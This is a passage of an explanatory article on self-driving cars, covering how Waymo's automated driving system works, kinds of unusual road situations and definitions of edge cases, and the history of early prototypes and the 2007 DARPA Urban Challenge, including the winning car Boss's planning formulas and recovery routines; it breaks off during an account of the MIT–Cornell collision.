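# Why routine driving was easy to automate and unusual situations still decide the safety of self-driving cars

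## Routine driving, unusual situations and the three claims

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. It does this with an automated driving system, which NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, defines as hardware and software that can together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The best-known operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its cars have covered more than 200 million miles without a driver, and in November 2026 they carried passengers in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

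Most of that driving is routine, or nominal, driving, in which the road, the vehicle and the other road users all behave as the designers expected. On an ordinary trip across town, for example, the car pulls away from the kerb, keeps its lane, follows a van at a safe distance, stops at a red light and takes its turn at a four-way stop.

A construction worker at a corner might hold a stop sign in one hand and wave traffic on with the other. Futurism's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Flummoxed by Construction Worker's Hand Signals* describes a video from early 2025 of a Waymo car in roughly this position. The car jerked to a halt and did not make its left turn. The cause is unclear, though the stop sign is the obvious candidate. Most human drivers would probably have followed the worker's wave. Situations like this, which depart from what the designers expected, are called off-nominal.

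### How an automated driving system works

The system repeats the same sequence of steps many times a second, starting with the sensors. Lidar measures the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings by firing laser pulses and timing their return. Cameras capture signs and the colours of traffic lights. Radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust that would block a camera's view, as Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains. Waymo's cars also have microphones, which can often pick up a siren and its direction before the ambulance comes into view.

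The next step is localisation, or finding the car's exact position. Satellite signals drop out too easily for this, so Waymo maps each area in advance, down to kerbs and crosswalks, and the car matches its live sensor readings against the map. Perception then turns the readings into a list of objects, such as a cyclist, a parked van or a green light. Prediction works out several paths each moving object might take. Planning picks a path and a speed for the car, and control converts them into steering, throttle and braking.

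Developers once wrote a separate program for each job, such as finding pedestrians or reading traffic lights. Waymo has since moved to fewer, larger machine-learning models. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that merges the sensor data and a slower vision-language model, trained on images and text together, that interprets strange scenes. The company's example is a vehicle on fire, where the sensible thing is to turn round even if the lane beside it is physically clear. A separate validation layer checks every proposed path before the car follows it.

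Some competitors prefer a single "end-to-end" model that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, objected in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models hallucinate and that a moving car cannot start over when they do. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, told Tech Brew that end-to-end models help a vehicle reason through scenes it has never encountered. They disagree mostly about unusual scenes, since lane-keeping needs little reasoning.

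Each step in the chain relies on assumptions. The map describes the road as it was at the last update. Perception works best on objects that resemble those in the training data, prediction on people who move as people usually do, and planning at junctions where the posted rules apply. The worker with the stop sign violates the assumptions behind at least prediction and planning.

### Kinds of off-nominal situation

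Expectations can fail in many ways, and it helps to sort them by what has changed.

- Rare objects. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball.
- Rare road layouts. In spring 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix missed ramp-closure signs and drove into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.
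- Rare behaviour. California's highway police sometimes run a "traffic break", in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all lanes to hold everyone back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes a Waymo car that tried to drive past one.
- Bad weather. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected the water, slowed down and kept going, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records.
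- Faults in the vehicle. The main computer may fail in mid-trip. Waymo's cars have a second one, always running, that can bring the car to a stop, as well as backup steering, brakes and power.
- Failures of infrastructure. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the law professor William Widen collected robotaxi incidents for a paper on what safety should mean. As Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, recount, one group of cars came to a standstill after a concert reportedly overloaded the mobile phone network. The concert was not even on that street.
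- New combinations of familiar things. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic by hand. Crossing traffic then hid the officer and the junction looked clear. The car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).

These kinds overlap, and some are much easier to handle than others. Engineers can list the parts of a car that might break and fit a spare for each, but nobody can list all the combinations. Olson also thinks that odd objects, which general-purpose vision algorithms handle fairly well, are an easier problem than situations that require reasoning about human behaviour. The flooded road suggests that judgement in general is also harder than detection, since the car drove on even though its sensors had found the water.

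### The operational design domain

No developer tries to automate driving on every road and in every kind of weather at once. Each system has an operational design domain, which the safety standard ISO 21448 defines as the "specific conditions under which the system is designed to function". These conditions can include limits on roads, speeds, weather and times of day.

The importance of those limits depends on whether a human is driving. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, a form of driver assistance, the car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the human must watch the road throughout. NHTSA's summary for motorists is "You drive, you monitor". If fog comes down, the human is supposed to notice and take over. At Level 4, the system does all the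 driving within a limited area, and everyone on board is a passenger.

Koopman and Widen argue that when a car has no driver, the job of keeping it inside its domain falls by default to the automated system. The system may have to refuse a trip, and it needs a safe response if a sudden storm or road closure takes the car outside its domain mid-trip. The standard response is to seek a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, but even this can do harm if the car stops in front of a fire engine.

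Companies and regulators can also narrow a domain. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo began excluding times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. It used weather controls and map changes, and applied the restriction to all 3,791 vehicles in the recall. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The number of failures can therefore fall because the software improved or because the domain shrank.

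### What "edge case" means

When a robotaxi makes a mistake in public, someone usually calls it an edge case. The term has at least three meanings, and people's conclusions depend partly on which one they have in mind.

An edge case most commonly means a situation that is rare in the world. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) quotes an earlier definition by Koopman and others in which "rare" is relative, meaning that the situation comes up too seldom for the designers to have planned for it but often enough across a full-sized fleet to be a problem. Waymo (2026) similarly describes one-in-a-million events that its cars meet regularly because they drive millions of miles a week.

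In stricter engineering usage, an "edge case" has one parameter at its limit, such as exceptionally poor visibility. A "corner case" combines conditions that are each normal, such as moderate rain, a curve, dense traffic and sudden braking. Few writers keep to this distinction, and Rahmani and colleagues cover both under one heading.

The remaining meaning depends on the training data and not on how often the situation comes up on the road. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) define it mathematically in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*. Let x be a sensor reading, y its correct label, and P the probability distribution of the training data. The reading is a corner case if and only if P(x, y) ≈ 0. It may show a kind of object missing from the training labels, or familiar objects under unfamiliar conditions such as fog. No two camera images are identical, so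 in practice one has to estimate P from how close a new image lies to the old ones. A corner case therefore stops being one when developers add enough examples of it to the training set. Schmidt and colleagues argue for this approach on the grounds that lists based on human intuition contain errors. One such list includes traffic jams as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler sell systems that operate only in traffic jams.

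Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, argued in 2026 that this is also the useful meaning for safety. A car may handle a situation badly if the training data under-represent it, he writes, regardless of whether the situation is rare or people find it rare. Yellow raincoats are common, but a perception system his team once tested had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

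Koopman describes several ways training data can fall short. A system trained on dry and wet roads may have no relevant data for a damp road, which lies between the two, or a frozen one, which lies far outside both. Other events are part of normal driving but so rare that even a large sample misses them. He expects driving to have a heavy-tailed distribution, with so many of these rare events that their combined risk is too large to ignore.

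The hardest gaps involve only familiar things. Koopman gives the example of a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any decent training set contains. In one scene, the pole is fixed in the ground and a person is resting a hand on it. The car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. In the other, a construction worker is holding the pole, and the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The two images may differ only in whether the pole touches the pavement or whether the person wears a high-visibility vest, yet the correct behaviour is different. More pictures of stop signs would not help much, because the system needs examples of the relation between the sign and the person, or some way to work it out.

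Koopman accepts that his definition makes every mistake by the car an edge case, apart from equipment defects. That makes sense for an engineer who wants every mistake taken seriously, but it also means that the claim "the remaining failures are edge cases" could never be false. The definition may also attribute failures to missing data when they have another cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes Waymo's entries into freeway construction zones partly to a failure to recognise the zones and partly to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second problem looks more like bad weighing of risks than an unfamiliar scene. A test of where failures occur therefore has to define "unusual" as rare on the road. Thin training data is one possible explanation of a failure, and it needs separate evidence.

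### The three claims

The idea that routine driving was easy to automate and unusual situations are hard contains three separate claims. Any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

1. Routine competence comes early. On this view a capable team can get a car to follow lanes, keep its distance and take turns at junctions within a year or two. Evidence against it would be early prototypes that needed constant rescue in ordinary traffic, or that succeeded only on routes their builders had cleared or rehearsed. A long delay between driving a normal route once and driving it thousands of times without error would also weaken the claim.

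2. The remaining failures lie in unusual situations. Regular failures in common situations would count against this, and some are already on record. Waymo's cars would stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and then set off again too soon, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). School buses are hardly exotic. Construction zones are more ambiguous. Waymo says that its cars pass through them safely more than 10,000 times a day, a figure that SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) quotes. So the zones themselves are routine, and the claim survives only if the few that went wrong differed from the rest in some way that investigators can identify.

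3. Safety in unusual situations is hard to demonstrate. The best evidence against this would be a method, whether road mileage, simulation or structured tests, that predicted how cars would handle such situations and then proved right. Waymo's crash record may go some way towards that. The company reports 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries, over miles that include plenty of odd moments. The school buses point the other way. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to fix the problem, and most of the violations that NHTSA is now examining came after the fix, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports.

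## How early prototypes learned routine driving, from the 1990s to the DARPA Urban Challenge

The claim that self-driving cars become competent at routine driving early rests mainly on a handful of cars that university teams built between 1995 and 2007. The cars quickly became good at this, but humans sometimes still did a lot for them, and how well the cars support the claim depends on what those humans did.

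### The long drives of 1995

On 23 July 1995, Carnegie Mellon University researchers Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem left Pittsburgh for San Diego in NavLab 5, a converted Pontiac minivan. The trip took eight days, and the van steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, or about 98 percent, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). The Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5* notes that the van only steered, while the researchers worked the throttle and brake.

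The steering program, RALPH, estimated the centre of the lane from video, using painted markings, road edges, ruts and the position of the car ahead. According to Jalopnik, Pomerleau wrote it between about January and April or May of the same year, after scrapping an earlier system. The program was only a few months old when it steered across the continent, but the university had been working on self-driving vehicles for a decade. The researchers still had to take the wheel because of low sun, shadows and newly paved roads without markings.

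A group in Munich under the engineer Ernst Dickmanns automated more of the task. In November 1995 its car, VaMP, drove more than 1,600 km on a trip from Munich to Odense in Denmark, controlling speed as well as steering. *A.3.8 Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, a page on Dickmanns's own website, Dyna-Vision, reports that the car reached 180 km/h, rarely strayed more than 20 cm from the centre of its lane and once went about 160 km without interruption. It changed lanes more than 400 times, but the safety driver triggered each change because the cameras did not cover the area behind the car. At top speed the safety driver also had to look out for distant obstacles.

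VaMP drove roughly 95 percent of the way by itself, but its vision system needed a reset about every 9 km on average, and a human had to help with almost half of the resets. The share of distance automated is therefore a poor measure of how often somebody has to step in.

Dickmanns listed the lack of colour vision among VaMP's weaknesses. Construction sites on the route had yellow lines beside the usual white ones, and the car's black-and-white cameras could not tell them apart. Thirty-one years later, Waymo's driverless cars were barred from California's freeways because of construction zones.

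### The DARPA races

The next push came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Congress wanted a third of the military's ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and existing research programmes looked unlikely to achieve that, so DARPA offered prize money for a driverless race across the Mojave Desert. In March 2004 the best vehicle covered 7.3 miles of a 142-mile course, and the press called the race a failure. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a new 132-mile course, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Neither course had moving traffic (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009, *Autonomous Driving in Traffic*).

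The third race, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, added traffic. The cars had to obey California's traffic rules on a network of streets they shared with each other and about 50 cars with human drivers. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) reports that 53 of the 89 registered teams got to demonstrate simple driving to DARPA, which invited 36 to the qualifying event. DARPA had planned for 20 finalists but thought only 11 were safe enough to share the streets with people. Six finished the 85 km course, three of them without human intervention.

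Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe that Carnegie Mellon had converted with General Motors and other companies, won. It finished in 4 hours and 10 minutes, averaging about 14 mph. Stanford's car, Junior, took 19 minutes longer.

### How Boss followed a road

Boss's software worked in layers. A mission planner chose the streets, a behavioural layer decided when to change lanes or proceed at a junction, and a motion planner worked out the exact path and speed. The engineers wrote nearly all of this as explicit rules and formulas, then tuned the constants by experiment.

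To follow a lane, the motion planner started from a line down the lane's centre and placed a row of target points across the lane at a fixed distance ahead, one on the centreline and the others to either side. It computed two paths to each target: a smooth curve that began with the wheels at their current angle, and a path that began with an abrupt change of steering in case the car had to swerve. The planner used a model of the Tahoe, including its turning circle and the delay in its controls, to produce only paths that the car could drive.

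The planner then scored every path, taking off points for passing close to an obstacle or another vehicle, straying from the centreline, or being jerky. The car drove the path with the best score. On an empty road, that was the path down the middle. If a parked car jutted into the lane, the paths near it scored badly and one slightly further away scored best. The same calculation covered both cases, so the planner needed no special rule for parked cars.

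This only works if the car can locate the lane. Boss's satellite positioning was accurate to about 10 cm at its best, but a few overhanging branches could block the correction signal, and recovering it took around half an hour. Boss therefore also used lasers pointed down at the road to detect painted lane markings, and its software shifted the position estimate until the markings matched the map. In one test, the team covered the antennas with aluminium caps to block reception. Boss kept to its lane for more than 5.7 km, while the uncorrected position estimate drifted by up to 2.5 m, enough to put the car in the next lane or off the road.

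For following another car, Boss used the old rule of thumb of one vehicle length for every 10 mph:

- desired gap = vehicle length × (speed in mph ÷ 10), or a fixed minimum if that is larger
- commanded speed = speed of the car ahead + gain × (actual gap − desired gap)

With a vehicle length of 5 m, the desired gap is 10 m at 20 mph and 15 m at 30 mph. If the car ahead is doing 20 mph and the gap is 14 m, Boss drives slightly faster than 20 mph until the extra 4 m has gone, then matches the other car's speed. (The second formula as Urmson and colleagues print it leaves out the speed of the car ahead, although their text defines the term. Without it the car would stop whenever the gap was exactly right.)

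To change lanes, Boss had to find a slot in the next lane. If there were two cars in that lane, it had three slots to consider: in front of both, between them or behind both. For each slot, the software checked whether Boss could get there and keep the proper distance from every other vehicle, and whether the slot was closing. It also calculated how far Boss could travel before catching up with the vehicle ahead. Suppose Boss is doing 12 m/s and a car 40 m ahead is doing 4 m/s. Boss gains 8 metres every second, so it catches up after 5 seconds. It travels 60 m in that time, and has to complete the lane change within that distance. On a road with several lanes in the same direction, Boss took the foremost slot that worked, to save time. When it had to use the oncoming lane to pass a stopped vehicle, it took the nearest workable slot, to get back sooner.

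### How Boss took its turn at junctions

At a four-way stop, the first car to arrive goes first. Boss's engineers had the software work out the order by monitoring the stop lines instead of tracking each car as it arrived, because the sensors were not reliable enough for tracking. A tracked car could disappear for a moment or show up as several small objects.

Boss's engineers defined a box around each stop line, reaching 3 m back along the lane, with a metre of padding on all sides. When a car's front bumper entered a box, the software recorded the time. It sorted the occupied boxes by arrival time, including Boss's own, and Boss went when its box reached the top of the list. A box stayed occupied for a short time after its car disappeared, so a flickering sensor reading did not make a car lose its turn. For near-ties, the software counted cars on the right as arriving half a second earlier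 and cars on the left as arriving half a second later, in effect giving way to the right. If no car moved for 10 seconds, Boss went anyway, at no more than 5 mph.

Before pulling out across moving traffic, Boss compared the time it needed to cross or join each lane with the time available.

- Time needed to cross a lane = time to get through the junction + delay in the system + spacing between vehicles. For a lane that Boss is joining, the time to get up to speed replaces the time to get through the junction if it is longer.
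- Time available = distance of the approaching car from the point where the two paths meet ÷ the car's worst-case speed. The worst-case speed is the measured speed plus one standard deviation, a measure of how uncertain the reading is.

The gap counts as open when the time available is longer than the time needed in every lane. It then has to stay open for one second before Boss moves, again because a car might have briefly dropped out of the sensor data.

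Suppose Boss is at a stop sign, about to turn left onto a two-lane road with a limit of 30 mph, or 13.4 m/s. It has to cross the traffic coming from the left and join the lane of traffic coming from the right. This example uses the real formulas with invented numbers. The turn is 16 m long and Boss accelerates at a gentle 2 m/s², so it takes 4 seconds to get through the junction and 6.7 seconds to reach 30 mph. The system delay is half a second and the spacing is one second. A car is approaching in each lane at a measured 11 m/s, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, so the worst-case speed is 12 m/s.

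| | Lane to cross (from the left) | Lane to join (from the right) |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 4 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.5 s | 6.7 + 0.5 + 1 = 8.2 s |
| Distance of approaching car | 70 m | 96 m |
| Time available | 70 ÷ 12 = 5.8 s | 96 ÷ 12 = 8.0 s |
| Gap | open | closed |

Boss waits because the gap in the second lane is 0.2 seconds too short. If Boss had used the measured speed of the car in that lane, 11 m/s, instead of the worst-case speed, it would have calculated that the car was 8.7 seconds away and started its turn.

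After both cars pass, only one car is approaching from the right, 100 m away at the same speed. That gives Boss 8.3 seconds, which is long enough to pull out. A second later, before Boss has moved, the car is 89 m away and the remaining 7.4 seconds are too short. If the car had been 125 m away, 9.5 seconds would have remained after the one-second wait, and Boss would have pulled out.

The method implicitly assumes that other drivers roughly keep to the speed limit. To save effort, Boss considered only cars within a certain distance, which it calculated as the top speed for the lane times the time needed, plus a safety margin. In the example, that is 13.4 × 8.2, or 110 m, plus perhaps 10 m. A driver speeding at 50 mph (22 m/s) from 150 m away would still be outside this zone after the one-second wait, so Boss would pull out and the other driver would have to brake hard. Boss also had no procedure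 for abandoning a turn once it had started one, and relied on general collision avoidance from then on. The assumption is reasonable on a course where the organisers supply the drivers.

None of these rules is very complicated. A driver's handbook already spells out turn-taking and following distances, and much of the engineers' work was getting the rules to work with noisy sensors. This probably explains much of why routine driving was automated quickly. In their 2009 article, Urmson and colleagues expected many of the remaining problems to need machine learning, because the models involved are difficult to write down explicitly.

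### Sixteen months of work

Boss took 16 months to develop and drove itself a little over 3,000 km in that time, perhaps two months' driving for an average American. Progress came late, with tests of the whole car covering less than 16 km in February 2007 and more than 1,500 km in the first three weeks of October.

The tests followed a playbook of more than 250 driving events, from stopping correctly at a stop sign to getting through a jammed junction. The team reran some of these events about once a week, and daily before major milestones, to check that software changes had not broken something else. It also ran endurance tests of at least six hours or 60 miles. One of these revealed that a 2 mm gash in a wire had been cutting all of Boss's electrical power, a fault that could well have ended its race.

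Sixteen months slightly understates how long the achievement took, because Carnegie Mellon had been building self-driving vehicles since the 1980s and had entered both desert races. But the team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had entered neither, and its car still finished fourth after 18 months. *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle*, by Leonard, How and colleagues, describes how the team did it. They first fitted a Ford Escape with a few sensors so that they could start testing, then replaced it once the real car was ready. They bought the computer-controlled steering and pedals from a firm that adapts cars for disabled drivers. They aimed to get a first version of every module working solidly in time to qualify, and put off making the code efficient. As a result, the car carried so many computers that it needed its own generator.

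The MIT result is the better evidence that a capable team could reach this level in under two years, but it is weaker evidence that any capable team could. Most of the 36 teams at the qualifying event had some kind of working car, yet 30 of the 36 did not finish the race.

### What made the course manageable

The race took place on the streets of a decommissioned air force base in Victorville, California, which DARPA had closed to the public. Twenty-four hours before the race, each team received a digital file showing the position of every road, the number of lanes, the junctions and the parking spaces. Boss's team refined the shapes of the roads by hand using aerial photographs. On race day, a second file listed the checkpoints the car had to visit. Teams therefore did not know their exact route in advance, but the car never had to work out for itself whether it was on a road, at a junction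 or in a parking area.

Cars in the Urban Challenge drove at 30 mph or less. Chase vehicles followed them, and officials often paused a single car by radio or froze the whole course. Time spent paused did not count against a car that had not caused the pause. DARPA also promised that the parking space a car was heading for would be empty.

Urmson and colleagues acknowledge that the Urban Challenge had no pedestrians, traffic lights, aggressive drivers or bumper-to-bumper traffic. They do not list cyclists among the omissions, and the rules included bicycles among the things a car must not hit, but the only moving traffic in the final seems to have been the robots and DARPA's cars.

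These omissions greatly simplified the software. Boss treated anything moving in a lane or parking lot as a vehicle and everything else as an obstacle. As a result, it would wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car while it tried to distinguish between them. The delay was merely annoying on an air base, but on a street with pedestrians, a car that recognises only vehicles and obstacles has no basis for predicting that someone at the kerb is about to step out.

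The Urban Challenge therefore supports the claim that early prototypes could handle routine driving, but only under favorable conditions. Within about 18 months, several teams built cars that could keep a lane, follow traffic and take turns at junctions on a well-mapped course with low speeds and no pedestrians. Even there, some cars got stuck and two collided.

### Google's first routes

In 2009 Google began the self-driving project that later became Waymo and hired several veterans of the DARPA races, including Chris Urmson of the Boss team and Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team. Google's founders set them ten routes on ordinary public roads in California, each about 100 miles long. The car had to drive each route from start to finish without the person behind the wheel taking over. By late 2010 it had completed all ten.

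This is stronger evidence than the Urban Challenge, since Google had no control over who else was on the road. The test was still generous in letting the team retry a route after a failure. If a car needs rescuing once every 100 miles on average, and the failures are random, it will still complete a given 100-mile route on about 37 percent of its attempts, so about three tries per route would usually be enough. A car can therefore complete an impressive drive while still needing a person behind the wheel.

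### The promises for 2020

By 2015, several companies had announced that they would mass-produce self-driving cars before 2020 (Liu and Feng, 2022, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*). Their reasoning is mostly a matter of inference, but extrapolating from earlier progress would have made those dates look reasonable. In a year and a half, driverless vehicles had gone from covering 7 miles of desert to covering 132. Two years after that they were driving in traffic, and three years later they were on public roads. The people who had built the cars were confident too. Urmson and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the question was no longer whether vehicles would become autonomous, only when and where people could get one.

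Extrapolating from these milestones is misleading because each one showed only whether a car could complete a drive at all. A product depends on how rarely the car fails over millions of drives, in conditions that nobody has chosen. Engineers can make fast progress on getting a car to complete a drive while learning little about how often it would fail in everyday use.

Long demonstration drives had the same weakness. In 2015 an automated Audi from the car-parts company Delphi travelled 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York and drove itself for 99 percent of the way, according to Fox Business' *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip*. Carnegie Mellon's minivan had managed 98 percent twenty years earlier. The Audi was a far better machine, because it handled its own speed and lane changes, but the percentage barely reflected the improvement because it was already close to 100.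 Humans took over once in a construction zone with weaving traffic and once when the car would not move into a busy lane.

Some of the builders had seen the problem. In *Toward Robotic Cars*, written after the Urban Challenge, Thrun considered it "pretty obvious" that the main elements of autonomous driving (perception, planning and control) were in place. But he also noted that none of the DARPA races had tested rare events, such as moved lanes or construction zones that alter the flow of traffic, and that every component had to become orders of magnitude more reliable for practical use. Both assessments were right, but a hurried reader or an investor could easily have remembered only the first.

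Urmson and colleagues on the Boss team warned in 2008 that a fixed set of tests, like their own playbook, makes it too easy to build a car that passes the tests but struggles in a more varied world. They had tried to counter this by letting human drivers interact with Boss in unscripted traffic, but acknowledged that this could not guarantee a correct system.

The deadline passed without any mass production. In 2022 Liu and Feng wrote that no driverless (Level 4) vehicles were commercially available. This was a slight overstatement. Waymo had been selling driverless rides in part of the Phoenix area since 2020, but such services were tiny.

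Liu and Feng acknowledge many reasons for the delay but rank safety first, and they attribute the safety problem to the rarity of dangerous events in driving data. They do not compare this with other possible causes, such as cost or regulation, so their ranking is more a judgement than a finding. It is consistent with test results from California, though. By 2021, companies testing there were reporting a disengagement, in which a human takes over or the system hands back control, only about once every 50,000 miles. That was far better than the standards of 1995 or 2007, but the cars that companies had promised still had not arrived.

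Pomerleau's forecasts held up better than the industry's. During the 1995 drive, he and his colleagues predicted, too optimistically, that fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away. In 2015, he thought commercially available autonomous vehicles were probably still five or ten years off, which was about right, at least for robotaxis.

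## What went wrong in the Urban Challenge, according to the vehicles' logs

The Urban Challenge teams logged what their cars' sensors measured and what the software calculated, so they could replay a mistake and trace its cause. Several teams published what they found. Their cars could already follow lanes and take turns at junctions, so the logs are good early evidence of what still went wrong.

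### Four mistakes by the winning car

Urmson and colleagues analysed the times when Boss, Carnegie Mellon's winning car, got into difficulty. In four of them, Boss stopped or swerved for something that was not in its way.

In the first incident, during the qualifying event, Boss came to a blocked road and began a U-turn, and two of its wheels climbed the kerb. Backing off the kerb raised a cloud of dust, which the software recorded as an obstacle. The software would normally have erased the obstacle once the dust settled, but this dust was at the edge of the car's blind spot. The software never erased anything there, presumably because the sensors could not confirm that an object had gone. A branch overhanging the road behind Boss seemed to leave no room to reverse. Boss turned its wheels back and forth for about a minute until it had moved far enough for the sensors to detect that the space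 was empty.

On another qualifying course, DARPA had put concrete barriers right beside the lanes to protect spectators. Boss's team had drawn the inner lanes wrongly while adjusting the map by hand. Boss did not steer by those lanes, but its software used them to predict where other cars would go, so it predicted that the cars would cut into Boss's lane and leave too narrow a gap beside the barrier. Boss stopped for about 20 seconds, then crept forward and spent some time over the centre line.

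In the final, Boss approached another robot coming the other way, which partly hid the chase car behind it. Boss's software wrongly estimated the chase car's direction from the part it could detect, so the car appeared to be turning into Boss's lane. Boss braked and swerved towards a concrete wall, just as DARPA paused the whole course because of something happening elsewhere. When the race resumed, Boss was too close to the wall for its planner to find a safe path. It was stuck for about a minute, until its estimate of its own position happened to drift 2 cm sideways, which was just enough for the planner to find a path.

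The last mistake occurred while Boss was waiting behind a car at a stop line. When that car left, Boss didn't move. To save time, its planner checked whether a car was in the target spot before searching for a path. A bug kept the check from using up-to-date positions, so the planner still treated the spot as occupied. Boss eventually made a U-turn and took another route, which added 2.7 km, or about seven minutes at its average speed.

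### How Boss got itself unstuck

Boss escaped each time without human help. In these incidents, its recovery system mostly rescued the car from its own errors, although *Robust Mission Execution for Autonomous Urban Driving* (Baker, Ferguson and Dolan, 2008) presents the system as a way to deal with blocked roads, stalled vehicles and tight manoeuvres.

Boss's software always had a current goal, usually a position a short way ahead. A goal failed if the planner could not find a path to it, or if the car made less than 10 m of progress in 90 seconds, roughly the longest delay the team expected. The software then chose a new goal according to a number called the recovery level. Higher levels meant riskier attempts, generally further from the car or from the original goal. The level followed two rules:

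- After a failure, new level = 1 + the larger of the current level and the remembered level.
- After a success, the software remembers the current level and resets it to 0.

Suppose two goals fail in a row, raising the level to 2, and the next one succeeds. Boss returns to normal driving at level 0 but stores the earlier level of 2. If it immediately gets stuck again, the level jumps to 3, so Boss moves on to something more drastic instead of repeating what it just tried.

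The attempts themselves depended on where the car was:

- On a road, the "shimmy" routine tried goals 20 to 40 m ahead, then one 10 m behind the car to get a different view of the problem, then the forward goals again with small changes. If they all failed, Boss made a U-turn. On a one-way road it kept trying goals further ahead and no longer had to stay near its lane.
- At a junction, "jimmy" retried the same exit but let the car use the whole junction to reach it. After another failure, the software marked that way as blocked and looked for a different route. When it ran out of routes, it chose goals further and further away, with no need to keep to the road.
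- In a parking area, "shake" tried a triangular pattern of positions facing the original goal. After reaching any of them, Boss tried the original goal again.
- If these routines ran out of options, "bake" searched outwards along the road network, partly at random, for anywhere the car could get to.

A separate routine, "wiggle", ran alongside all of these. If Boss had not moved at least 1 m in five minutes, the routine picked a random spot nearby, slightly more often ahead than behind. Once Boss reached that spot, the software carried on as if it had just started up.

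Urmson and colleagues call this robustness a key element of winning. They count three occasions in the final when Boss might have asked for help if the rules had allowed it. Boss could have lost the race on any of them if it had been unable to free itself. Instead, it wasted only about 15 minutes and won by 19 minutes.

The system also worked without identifying why Boss was stuck. The software could not distinguish between a real car, a cloud of dust and a software bug, but moving a few metres and trying again could help with any of them. This let Boss handle some situations that nobody had anticipated.

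### Why such recovery is unacceptable on public roads

Trying maneuvers until one works is reasonable only if the failed attempts do no harm. The race had no pedestrians, and officials could halt any robot. On a public road, a car that leaves its lane or reverses at random could hit somebody. Boss's planner still avoided the obstacles it detected. It normally avoided oncoming lanes too, but Urmson and colleagues note in their 2009 article that the software could drop that preference when necessary.

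Other teams' cars also relaxed their rules when they got stuck. MIT's car, Talos, treated kerbs as passable after 30 seconds without progress. This was the right response on a steep gravel road in the final, where the software kept mistaking the curve of the road surface for a kerb. In a qualifying run, however, the relaxed rules let Talos cross real kerbs and head behind DARPA's observation tent to get round a roadblock, and officials had to step in, according to Leonard and colleagues. The software had no reliable way to tell a false kerb from a real one. Cornell University's car, Skynet, could even ignore obstacles, starting with the smallest, which on a street might include a child.

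A car can also fail because its safety rules are too strict. Wongpiromsarn and Murray's *Distributed Mission and Contingency Management for the DARPA Urban Challenge* describes a qualifying run that the California Institute of Technology's car, Alice, started with barriers less than a metre away on each side, closer than its normal safety distance allowed. Alice took about five minutes to work through its options and leave the start area, then spent more than ten minutes trying to park near another car, and ran out of time. The team reduced the required distance, and Alice finished the course on its next attempt.

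A car on a public road needs a more cautious way to fail. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, suggests in Robohub's *DARPA challenge mystery solved and how to handle Robocar failures* (2017) that a damaged car should get off the road and transfer its passengers to another car. He imagines a car that normally has one incident every million miles but becomes 100 times less safe when a part fails. Driving it a quarter of a mile in that state is as risky as 25 miles of normal driving, which is acceptable if it rarely happens. The argument works well for a broken sensor that the car can detect, but less well for Boss's mistakes, because the software did not detect any error in its picture of the road.

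### The collision between MIT and Cornell

About four and a half hours into the race, Talos and Skynet collided at little more than walking pace. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) reconstructs the accident from both cars' logs.

1. Skynet reached the junction first and had to turn beside a concrete barrier. Its software had drawn the lane by joining map points with straight lines, which cut off part of the curve. The barrier took up much of the remaining space, so tiny sensor errors could make the turn seem impossible, and Skynet kept braking.
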